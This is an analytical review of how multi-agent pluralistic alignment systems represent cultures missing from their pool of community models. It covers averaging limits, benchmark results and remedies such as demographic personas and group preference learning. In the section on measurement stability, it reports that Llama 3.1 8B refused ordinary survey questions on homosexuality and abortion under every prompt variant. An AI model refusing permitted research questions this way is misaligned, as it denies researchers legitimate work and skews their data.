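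### An average stays within its range

Suppose the city that may close its centre to cars also has residents on nearby islands, whose ferry lands in the centre. Only 15% of them support the closure, and the pool has no agent for them. After reading the three existing comments, the main model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so every possible average satisfies

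0.4 ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ ≤ 0.7

The population weights used earlier give 0.55. To compare this with the islanders' 0.15, let P = (0.55, 0.45) and Q = (0.15, 0.85), with the midpoint M = (0.35, 0.65). Then

KL(P‖M) = 0.55 log₂(0.55/0.35) + 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.65) ≈ 0.120

KL(Q‖M) = 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.35) + 0.85 log₂(0.85/0.65) ≈ 0.146

distance = √[½(0.120 + 0.146)] ≈ 0.36

The best possible weights put everything on the villages' comment, which gives 0.40. The midpoint is then (0.275, 0.725), the two divergences are about 0.052 and 0.064, and the distance is still 0.24. To choose those weights, a designer would also have to know that the islanders oppose the plan.

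A population absent from the pool can still be represented well. If half the islanders supported the closure, the default answer of 0.55 would be at a distance of only 0.04. The limit matters for populations whose opinions are more extreme than anything the pool produces. On questions with more than two options, the limit applies to each option separately.

### Does naming the culture remove the limit?

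A good objection to this argument is that when *Modular Pluralism* answers a country's survey questions, the prompt also names the country, so the main model can use what it knows about that country while reading each comment. If the city's prompt mentioned the islanders, the three probabilities might fall to 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10. The weighted average would then be 0.22, at a distance of only 0.08. The limit therefore applies to the distributions the main model produces, which can differ from the opinions of the communities in the pool.

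How far those distributions move depends on what the main model knows and how much it relies on the comment. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested both with 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented norm is to open it later, and a false version of the norm is to open it immediately. Three models wrote advice for each situation, and two other models judged whether it matched the documented norm:

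| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor norm | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Naming the country improved the advice by 14 to 23 points, which supports the objection. But adding a false norm made the advice worse than giving no information. In a smaller sample, with the false norm added, Llama followed the documented norm in only 26% of the situations it had answered correctly from the country's name alone. This rose to 89% when the researchers blocked it from using the words of the false norm, and Gemma's rate rose from 18% to 86%. The models still had the correct information about the country, but the false statement in the prompt overrode it.

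This is only an analogy for a pool. The benchmark's false norms contradict the truth about the named country, whereas the villages' comment accurately describes a different community, so an ill-fitting comment would probably do less damage. Presentation also made a large difference. When the false norm was attributed to a guide to local customs, correct advice fell to 8% or less in every model. Adding that the user doubted the norm raised the figures to 43%, 60% and 91%. A main model may therefore be more likely to misapply a comment if the prompt presents it as helpful information without specifying whose view it is.

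Some evidence also suggests that naming a country may not move the answers far enough. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave very similar answers for different countries, near the middle of almost every cultural scale. If the main model does the same after reading each comment, its average will also be near the middle, and the errors will be largest for countries with unusual opinions.

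### Choosing the best of several poor comments

In the steerable mode, the main model is instructed to pick the comment that best reflects the requested group, with no option to answer that none of them does. It can therefore pick a comment that fits the islanders badly if the other two fit worse.

For the islanders, the main model would probably choose the villages' comment, since it is the only one against the closure. The answer would correctly oppose the plan, but for the wrong reasons, citing rural buses and the hospital when the islanders' concern is that they couldn't drive off their ferry. A multiple-choice test would mark this answer as correct. If the city then offered to exempt villagers' cars, the villages' agent would support the plan, and the system would give the wrong answer for the islanders.

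The main model could correct the mismatch, especially if the final prompt mentions the islanders, but the results with false norms give reason to doubt that it would do so reliably. Those results don't show how often selection fails in a real pool. That rate would also depend on how unusual the missing group is.

### A view that no agent raises

In the Overton mode, the islanders' objection appears in the answer only if the main model adds it. Main models do add material of their own, so this may happen, but a model may recognise a view without mentioning it unprompted. When Arif and colleagues gave models the country's name and two possible actions, the models chose the documented action 76% to 87% of the time. When the same models wrote advice freely, only 58% to 75% of it matched the norm.

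The problem is likely to be worse when the question doesn't name a country, as general moral questions often don't. When no country was named, the models' free-form advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. A main model left to supply the views missing from a pool may therefore tend to supply ones that are common in English-speaking countries. But these models were giving a single piece of advice, and a model asked for a range of views might do better.

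Readers who don't know about the ferry would have trouble noticing the omission, because an answer that covers clean air, bus services and access to the hospital looks complete. An islander might notice, but a council member from the suburbs probably wouldn't. In the steerable mode, a wrong answer at least mentions the islanders, which gives them something to dispute.

### Too little text, or text by outsiders

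Both the main model and the agents depend on what people have written about a culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items. Just over half were users' conversations with AI models, and most of the rest came from datasets for different stages of training. About 65% of the pretraining documents had cultural content, compared with 12% of the prompts for instruction training, 18% of those for alignment and under 1% of those for reasoning. The paper calls this a consistent decline, although the share is higher in the alignment data than in the instruction data.

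The size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers labelled whole documents for pretraining but only users' prompts for the later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention a culture. Human annotators also disagreed a great deal about what counts as cultural: Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language.

The geographical imbalance is more directly relevant to missing cultures. The 50 places that appeared most often in the cultural part of the pretraining sample included only one African country and one South American country. The sample had 100,000 documents in English and up to 10,000 in each other language, so it gave small languages far more weight than they have in the full corpus.

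Models appear to learn less about cultures that are scarce in their training data. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined 110 cultures and found that models had memorised more foods and clothes for cultures with more pretraining documents. However, a model can know a country's food without knowing its opinions. "Non-Western" is also a poor proxy for "scarce in the training data". In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), models often knew more facts about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain.

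Who wrote the text may matter as much as how much of it there is. Sahu and colleagues give an example from CultureBank, the source of the continent models in *Modular Pluralism*, in which a traveller who has heard that Americans are friendly asks how to approach them. A model trained on such text learns what visitors notice and expect, which can differ from what residents think.

Text by insiders has gaps too, because people seldom explain customs that everyone around them already knows. *CARE* (2025) gives this as a likely reason why asking questions in a culture's own language helped less with social norms than with opinions. This evidence about authorship is indirect, because the study compared languages rather than insider and outsider writers.

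### The language of the question

*Modular Pluralism* ran all its tests in English, including those for Japan and Argentina. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that asking a question in a country's own language can significantly improve how well a model's answers match opinions there. Part of the error for a country outside the pool may therefore come from asking in English, and an agent trained on English texts wouldn't necessarily fix that.

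Using the local language does not always help. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) tested whether models describe depression as people in different cultures do. Using the local language improved the match in 15 of 30 settings, and the overall change was not significant (p = 0.90). DeepSeek improved significantly, while GPT got worse. In *CARE*, the advantage of the native language shrank for norms and everyday knowledge, and sometimes reversed.

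The effect of language therefore seems to depend on the model and the subject. The evidence for using the local language is strongest for opinion surveys, but even there, a model that handles the language badly may lose more than it gains. *Do You Know About My Nation?* found that models could contain a good deal of knowledge about a country but be unable to express it well in that country's main language.

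### What weights should an absent population get?

The weights in the distributional mode have no clear meaning for a country outside the pool. No share of Kenya's population corresponds to "left-leaning American news", so a census can't provide the right weight.

Accurate population shares may not help much either. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, simulated groups within each country from traits such as age, gender and religion, then averaged their answers. With all four main models, weighting the groups equally matched GlobalOpinionQA slightly better than weighting them by estimated population share, by 0.002 to 0.008. Groups with larger population weights tended to have larger errors, so weighting by population gave the less accurate estimates more influence. The population weights were approximate, because the method multiplied the shares for each trait as if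 the traits were independent.

A developer can instead learn the weights from a country's past survey answers. Wu and colleagues tested one such method, Prompts to Proxies, on 19 countries. Its distances ranged from 0.290 to 0.360, compared with 0.305 to 0.315 for *Modular Pluralism* with equal weights, and it was clearly better with only one of the four main models. The two systems use different agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The method can't produce weights for a country without survey data, and many absent cultures probably have none.

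### Agents that make the same mistakes

Averaging works best when the agents' errors differ and partly cancel. Suppose each of n agents has an error that varies from question to question with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The error of their average then has the standard deviation

σ √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If each agent's error has a standard deviation of σ, the average error of six agents has a standard deviation of 0.41σ when their errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.82σ, and even an unlimited number of agents would only reduce it to 0.77σ.

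The six community models in *Modular Pluralism* all started as copies of one Mistral model, so they are likely to share some of its errors about cultures that their fine-tuning texts don't cover. One result from Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. When Mistral was also the main model, the pool did slightly worse than a prompt that only named the country, with a distance of 0.329 versus 0.322. With the other three main models, the pool did better by 0.04 to 0.08. But Mistral also had the lowest distance without the pool, so it had less room to improve.

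Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), five of eight models were closest to the United States among six countries when the prompt named no country. Two of the five came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were further from China than from any other country. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were instead closest to Iran. The study measured models' default answers, so it provides only indirect evidence that agents would make the same mistakes when speaking for a particular community.

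### Labels that cover too many people

A pool can leave out a population that it appears to include. For example, 55% of Nigerian adults and 30% of Kenyan adults call divorce morally unacceptable. An African agent that reflected the average of those two figures would be more than 12 points off for both countries. A Nigerian agent could also leave out a minority within Nigeria.

Divisions within countries are common. In 57% of the country-question pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, Wu and colleagues found that no answer had more than 60% support. When they limited a system using Qwen2.5 7B to one perspective per demographic group, the distance between its answers and countries' answers rose from 0.21 to 0.31, and the distance between its answers and those of real subgroups rose from 0.27 to 0.38.

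Using several perspectives also makes an answer less certain, which can reduce the distance by itself. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the full method still gave concentrated answers to questions with a clear majority. The results support the view that variation within groups matters, but they can't show whether people in those groups would accept the simulated perspectives.

### How stable are the measurements?

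Some apparent misrepresentation may come from the survey format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

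They also told the models to answer as people from each country. The average distance between a model and a human population was 6.1 times the average distance between two human populations. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9 times, so people in another country were still usually a better guide to a population's answers than the model was. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a model's single choice with the average answer of many people. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

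More recent models can be unstable too. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten questions about values. They varied the tone of the instructions and the description of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ₍seed₎ + σ₍prompt₎) / σ₍culture₎

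where σ₍seed₎ is the spread across repeated runs, σ₍prompt₎ the spread across rewordings, and σ₍culture₎ the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of the world's values, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

The 42% figure is a cautious upper estimate, because adding the two kinds of noise gives a larger total than treating them as independent. The "signal" is the difference between models, not countries, and the prompts named no country. The study therefore shows how hard it is to locate a model's default values, but doesn't measure how well a model answers for Kenya when asked to.

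Small changes to a question's wording also affected the results. The median ratio was 1.45 when Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God", but 0.95 when they used the original survey's wording, which asks how important God is. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions. Countries disagree sharply on these subjects, so dropping the refused questions would remove some of the questions where an absent culture is most likely to fall outside a pool's range.

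Some comparisons are still useful despite this instability. If two systems receive identical questions, some effects of the format will be the same for both and cancel out. But a change in format may affect a pool's longer prompt differently from a plain prompt, and that difference won't cancel out. A difference as small as the pool's average gain of about 0.02 for Nigeria could plausibly disappear if the options were in reverse order. Before attributing such a result to a missing agent, researchers should check that it persists when they reorder the options and reword the instructions.

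## What can be done for a culture that no agent represents?

If people in a country get worse answers because the pool has no agent for them, the obvious remedy is to add one. That takes a body of text from their community, which may not exist or may be hard to collect. Other methods need less, such as a few survey answers or census figures, and some need nothing from the community. But a method that needs less from the community usually relies more on what the main model learned in pretraining, so the methods that are easiest to apply may work worst for the cultures with the least text online.

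### Adding a community model

One remedy is to add an agent for the missing culture. *Modular Pluralism* tested this by adding either its Asian or its African CultureBank model to the six political models and rerunning GlobalOpinionQA. The Asian model cut the average distance for Japan and India by 5.2%, and the African model cut it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. The paper reports that unrelated communities kept their existing alignment, which suggests that the gain came from the new model's texts and not just from having a seventh comment.

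The gain is small in absolute terms. Starting from a distance of 0.30, the average for Nigeria with the political pool, a cut of 6.7% is 0.02. If the experiment used the paper's default of equal weights, the averaging itself may explain much of this. Let d be the old pool's answer and t the country's real distribution, and suppose the new comment leads the main model to exactly t. The new answer is

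d′ = (6d + t) / 7

so the error in each answer's share shrinks by only a seventh, or about 14%. The measured gains are a little under half of that.

The same thing happens in the example of the city that may close its centre to cars. Suppose the islanders get a community model, and its comment leads the main model to a "yes" probability of 0.15, which matches their real opinion. With equal weights, the city's answer falls from 0.57 to 0.46, which is still much too high if the question is about the islanders. Giving the island model all the weight would correct the answer, but then the other community models would contribute nothing.

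The experiment shows that developers can partly repair a gap that they have noticed and have texts for. It doesn't show that the system generalises, because the test countries come from the continents whose texts the developers had just added. Survey results revealed the gap for Nigeria, but a small community may have no such results, so its gap could go unnoticed. *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that collecting community texts on a large scale might be difficult, and that people who belong to several communities pose a further challenge.

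### An expert for each country, without a new model

*Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that needs fewer resources. It has 20 "experts", one per country, which are all configurations of a single language model, IBM's Granite 3.3. The paper is inconsistent about how the model is configured. The abstract describes soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the model's input while its parameters stay fixed. The discussion instead describes relying on prompt engineering, which normally means written instructions. Adding a country would take almost no work with written instructions, but soft prompts would still require some training.

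The system represents the user's profile as a vector u and the question's sensitive topics as a vector t, and combines them:

z = (λ₁t + λ₂u) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

The two λs set how much weight the topic and the user get. The system then consults up to five experts whose descriptions lie closest to z, and a final step merges their comments into one answer. If no expert is close enough, the system clusters the experts and picks those near the cluster centre closest to the user. For example, a user from Bolivia might get the experts for Brazil and Mexico.

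This fallback is the part most relevant to an absent culture, but the experiment did not test it on one. Its 100 simulated users came from 20 countries, apparently the same ones as the experts.

The main result is a rise in "cultural alignment" from 0.208 to 0.820. This score is the share of expert responses that came from countries another part of the system had listed as relevant, so it wouldn't change if the Kenyan expert described Kenya wrongly. It also correlated at 0.99 with the number of experts that responded, so it may mostly reflect how many the system consulted. The average response time rose from about 6 seconds to 45. These results are evidence that the router works as designed, but they don't show that people in those countries would recognise their views in the answers.

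### Predicting a group's answers from a few known ones

A community that can't supply a body of text may still be able to answer a short survey. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a small separate network to predict the rest of a group's answers from a few of them. In each data point, x is the main model's numerical representation of a question together with one possible answer, and y is the share of the group that chose that answer.

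At each training step, the method picks a group, reveals m of its n data points, and has the network predict the others. Training maximises the average of

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, x₁, y₁, …, xₘ, yₘ), for i = m+1, …, n

over groups and over different values of m. After many groups, the network has learned which answers tend to go together. It can then take a few answers from a new group and predict the rest without further training.

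Suppose nobody has asked the city's islanders about closing the centre to cars, but an old survey shows that they oppose higher parking fees and lower speed limits. If other neighbourhoods with similar answers also opposed restrictions on cars, the network would predict little support for the closure. This prediction could be right even if the network had no information about the ferry. But it would be a number without a reason, so it would help with the distributional mode and do little for the Overton mode.

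Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 American demographic groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. Its average scores were 7.1% higher than the best competing method's on OpinionQA and 8.4% higher on GlobalOpinionQA. The competitors included putting example answers in the prompt and fine-tuning a separate model for each group. Training and testing used separate groups, so the test groups were new to the network except for the answers they supplied, but they were not new to the pretrained models that produced the representations. Fourteen countries is also a small sample for learning how opinions vary around the world.

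"A few answers" here means answers to a few questions, each put to many people. Because y is a share of the group, estimating it with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 respondents. Polling 100 islanders on ten questions is still much less work than collecting enough text to fine-tune a model, and the answers come from the islanders themselves.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, also use a few examples, but for a different purpose. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, steers towards a profile of values, such as 0.9 for care and 0.8 for liberty on scales from 0 to 1. A language model scores all the candidate answers on each value, with five scored examples in the prompt to show how the scale works. The system then chooses the answer r whose scores s(r) are closest to the target t:

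r* = argmin ‖s(r) − t‖

If one answer scores 0.9 for care and 0.2 for liberty, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7, their distances from the target are 0.60 and 0.32, so the system picks the second. The examples contain nothing from the community, so someone still has to find out its profile.

On moral questions, the method chose the right answer 58.1% of the time with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and 58.9% with one of 70 billion. Describing the profile in the prompt instead gave 55.1% and 54.8%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so neither is very good. On a second dataset, which covers qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, the method reached 68.4% with the larger model, compared with 57.2% for prompting.

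Prompted models did badly when the target was low on every value, because they lean towards high-scoring answers by default. This matters for communities with unusual values. Scoring the answers first and then choosing the one closest to the target reduced this bias. However, the experiments did not involve any particular culture, and a single profile can't express disagreement within a community.

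### Building a population from census figures

*Demographic Pluralism*, the method that Wu and colleagues compared with the community pool, uses no opinion data from any country. For each question, a language model chooses which traits are relevant. Age and gender always count, and the model can add education, religion and ethnicity. The system lists every combination of these traits and estimates each one's share of the population by multiplying public statistics:

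w = P(trait 1) × P(trait 2) × …

It then drops combinations that don't occur or that the language model rates as implausible. For a question about Germany's influence in the European Union, one Belgian group consists of Christian men aged 15 to 64 with tertiary education, who make up about 11% of the population by this estimate.

Mistral 7B writes a persona for each group, then several different views that such a person might hold. In the Belgian example, the three views for a non-religious man with the same education are that Germany has too much influence, too little, and about the right amount. The main model reads each view separately and gives probabilities for the survey's answers. The system averages the probabilities within each group and then across groups. The median question had 16 groups and 44 views.

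Wu and colleagues tested the method on 131 countries. The table shows the average distance from the survey answers, with equal weights for the groups:

| Main model | Prompt naming the country | *Modular Pluralism* | *Demographic Pluralism* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

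With Mistral, the improvement over the community pool was between 9% and 16% for high-, medium- and low-resource countries. This is encouraging, but "resource" here refers to income and human development, not how much text a country has online.

On a separate set of questions, the method also beat, with three of the four main models, Cao and colleagues' approach of fine-tuning on real survey answers. One of these wins is doubtful because the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 7B probably went wrong. The fine-tuned model's distance was 0.539, far worse than the 0.394 from prompting alone. With Mistral, fine-tuning was clearly better (0.217 against 0.292), so survey data can still be worth using where it exists.

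All 131 countries were unseen only in the sense that the method never used their survey answers. The language models' pretraining data almost certainly covered these countries and may have included the published survey results. Everything a simulated Belgian says comes from a language model's associations with Belgians. Using a larger model to write the personas and views didn't help. When Qwen3 32B replaced Mistral, with Qwen2.5 7B as the main model, the distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279, and from 0.255 to 0.310 on health and environment questions.

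The method may also leave out the people who most need it. Wu and colleagues warn that the plausibility filter can remove real minority combinations of traits. The list of traits also limits who can appear. The city's islanders differ from their neighbours because they depend on a ferry, which no combination of age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity would reveal. The choice of traits can make a large difference. Adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the distance by 0.199 in one comparison on health and environment questions, and by 0.023 across GlobalOpinionQA.

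*CultureSPA* (2025) likewise tries to draw out cultural knowledge that a model already has. Neither approach can supply knowledge that the model lacks.

### Learning from what people do elsewhere

In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) train models on behaviour instead of opinions. They collected about 1.5 million advertisements aimed at Americans on Meta's platforms, with a breakdown of each one's audience by age, gender and state. After adjusting for the size of each group, they turned this data into 50 million training examples. The examples train the model to predict which group an advertisement appealed to most, write an advertisement for a particular group, or adapt one for a different audience.

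The premise is that groups with similar behaviour have similar opinions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between regions' similarity in advertising data and their similarity in survey answers, and a correlation of 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender. But the advertising data is an imperfect record of people's interests because it also reflects whom the advertiser was trying to reach, and adjusting for group size doesn't remove that influence.

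The researchers then tested the models on surveys that were not part of this training. For Llama 2 13B, the average similarity to the answers in GlobalOpinionQA rose modestly, from 84.0 to 87.3 in the paper's results table or from 83.8 to 85.6 in its text. On a test of cultural judgements labelled by Indians, the table shows a rise from 61.7 to 66.4. That test looks unreliable, though, because Vicuna 7B, a small chat model, scored 91.5 on the Indian questions, while GPT-4o scored 72.0.

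Other countries were therefore absent from the behavioural training, though not from pretraining. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the skill transfers because American audiences are culturally diverse. The training may instead have made the models better at answering opinion questions in general. The random-country control that Cao and colleagues used would help decide between these explanations.

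*ALPHA* also tested whether the models could track changing opinion, using American surveys from March to August 2023, after the base models' stated knowledge cutoffs. The score rose from 82.97 to 84.72 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 84.92 to 85.16 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers held out advertisements from after June 2023 for testing, so the training advertisements seem to run until then, and some may date from the same months as the surveys. The method would still be useful in that case, since advertising data is available sooner than most survey data. But it has little behaviour to learn from when a community's members rarely go online.

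### Collecting preferences between answers that differ

The most direct way to learn what a community prefers is to show its members several answers and ask them to choose. This fails if all the answers express the same values. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, users cannot show which kind they prefer by choosing among them.

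In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to measure how common the problem is. The survey used 60 everyday prompts. For each one, people chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that summarise much of the variation in the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression. People within each country varied widely on both.

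The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. Almost all the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Annotators usually choose between answers that a model produced independently. When a model produced four answers this way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time.

If each answer has the same chance p of being traditional, then 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15, which gives p ≈ 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. This estimate is rough because p differs between prompts and models. Asking a single model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values gave a 60% chance of including a traditional one. The share of sets with at least one answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues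 call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

They also tested whether models could learn from the resulting choices, using prompts from PRISM and four methods that ranged from examples in the prompt to reinforcement learning. GPT-4o chose the answer closest to a given value, and later judged whether the adapted model expressed that value more than the original did. With independently sampled answers, the fine-tuned models won only slightly more than half of these comparisons, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers, they won about 70% to 90%. The new data therefore contains a difference that models can learn, but because GPT-4o made both judgements, the test doesn't establish whether people with traditional values would approve of the result.

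The team used this sampling method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement both within and between countries.

The dataset doesn't help Kenya, but the sampling method could help a team that collects preferences there. The method's weakness is that the model still writes all the answers. For a culture that was nearly absent from pretraining, all four answers could miss what its people would want, and an annotator's choice of the least bad one would look like a real preference. Annotators should therefore be able to reject every answer, as they could in the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, and preferably write their own.

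### When should a system decline to speak for a community?

The remedies ask for very different things, and their tests left the relevant cultures out to different degrees:

| Method | What it needs from the community | Did training leave out the tested groups? |
|---|---|---|
| New community model | A body of text | No |
| *Whispers of Many Shores* | A description, or data for a soft prompt | No |
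| Group preference optimisation | Answers to a few survey questions | Yes, except for those answers |
| Few-shot comparative regression | A profile of its values | No culture tested |
| *Demographic Pluralism* | Population statistics | Yes, as far as survey answers are concerned |
| *ALPHA* | Nothing | Yes, for countries other than the United States |
| Community Alignment | People who compare answers | No new culture tested |

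None of these tests excluded a culture from pretraining. If a community has little text online, no survey results and no census category, a system may have no basis for representing it, in which case the system should say so.

The systems in the table always produce an answer. *Whispers of Many Shores* comes closest to detecting that a culture is missing, because it checks whether any expert is near enough to the user. When none is, it uses experts from the nearest cluster. It could also tell the user, for example, that it has no expert for Bolivia and that its answer draws on those for Brazil and Mexico. The check is fairly crude, since a user's profile can resemble an expert's description even if the user's community and the expert's disagree on the question.

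A useful rule for declining to answer would depend on how much evidence the system has about the community, not on how controversial the question is. This would differ from Llama 3.1 8B's refusals on the sensitive topics of homosexuality and abortion.

A better check uses real answers. If the islanders have answered ten survey questions, the system can predict each answer from the other nine and compare its errors with those of a simple baseline, such as the average for the whole city. If it does no better than the baseline, there is no evidence that its predictions capture anything specific to the islanders. Ten questions are too few to make a small improvement over the baseline meaningful, but they would reveal very poor predictions. If there are no survey answers, the system can only present its reply as a guess and explain the basis for it.

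Researchers could test a rule for when to decline by letting a system decline for some communities and measuring its error on the rest. Suppose the errors for five countries are 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.45, with an average of 0.29. If the system declines for the last country, the average for the others falls to 0.25. If it declines for the first, the average rises to 0.31. A good rule should produce a lower average error than declining at random. Researchers should also report how often the system declines, because it can reach a low error by answering only for well-documented countries.

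Declining to answer too often would harm the communities that already get the worst service, so a partial answer is often better. In the Overton mode, the system can present the views it has and add that no agent in the pool represents the islands. In the steerable mode, it can decline to answer as an islander but still mention that the ferry lands in the area that would close. In the distributional mode, it can report results for the rest of the city and leave the islanders' share blank.

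The amount of evidence needed also depends on how the answer will be used. A clearly labelled rough guess may be fine for someone choosing a gift, but not for a council deciding whether to close its centre. Wu and colleagues say that their method's estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with affected communities, especially in policy and health decisions. They also say that users should disclose that a model generated the estimates. In the city's case, a poll of 100 islanders would give the council a better answer than any of these methods, and would give the system some real answers to learn from.
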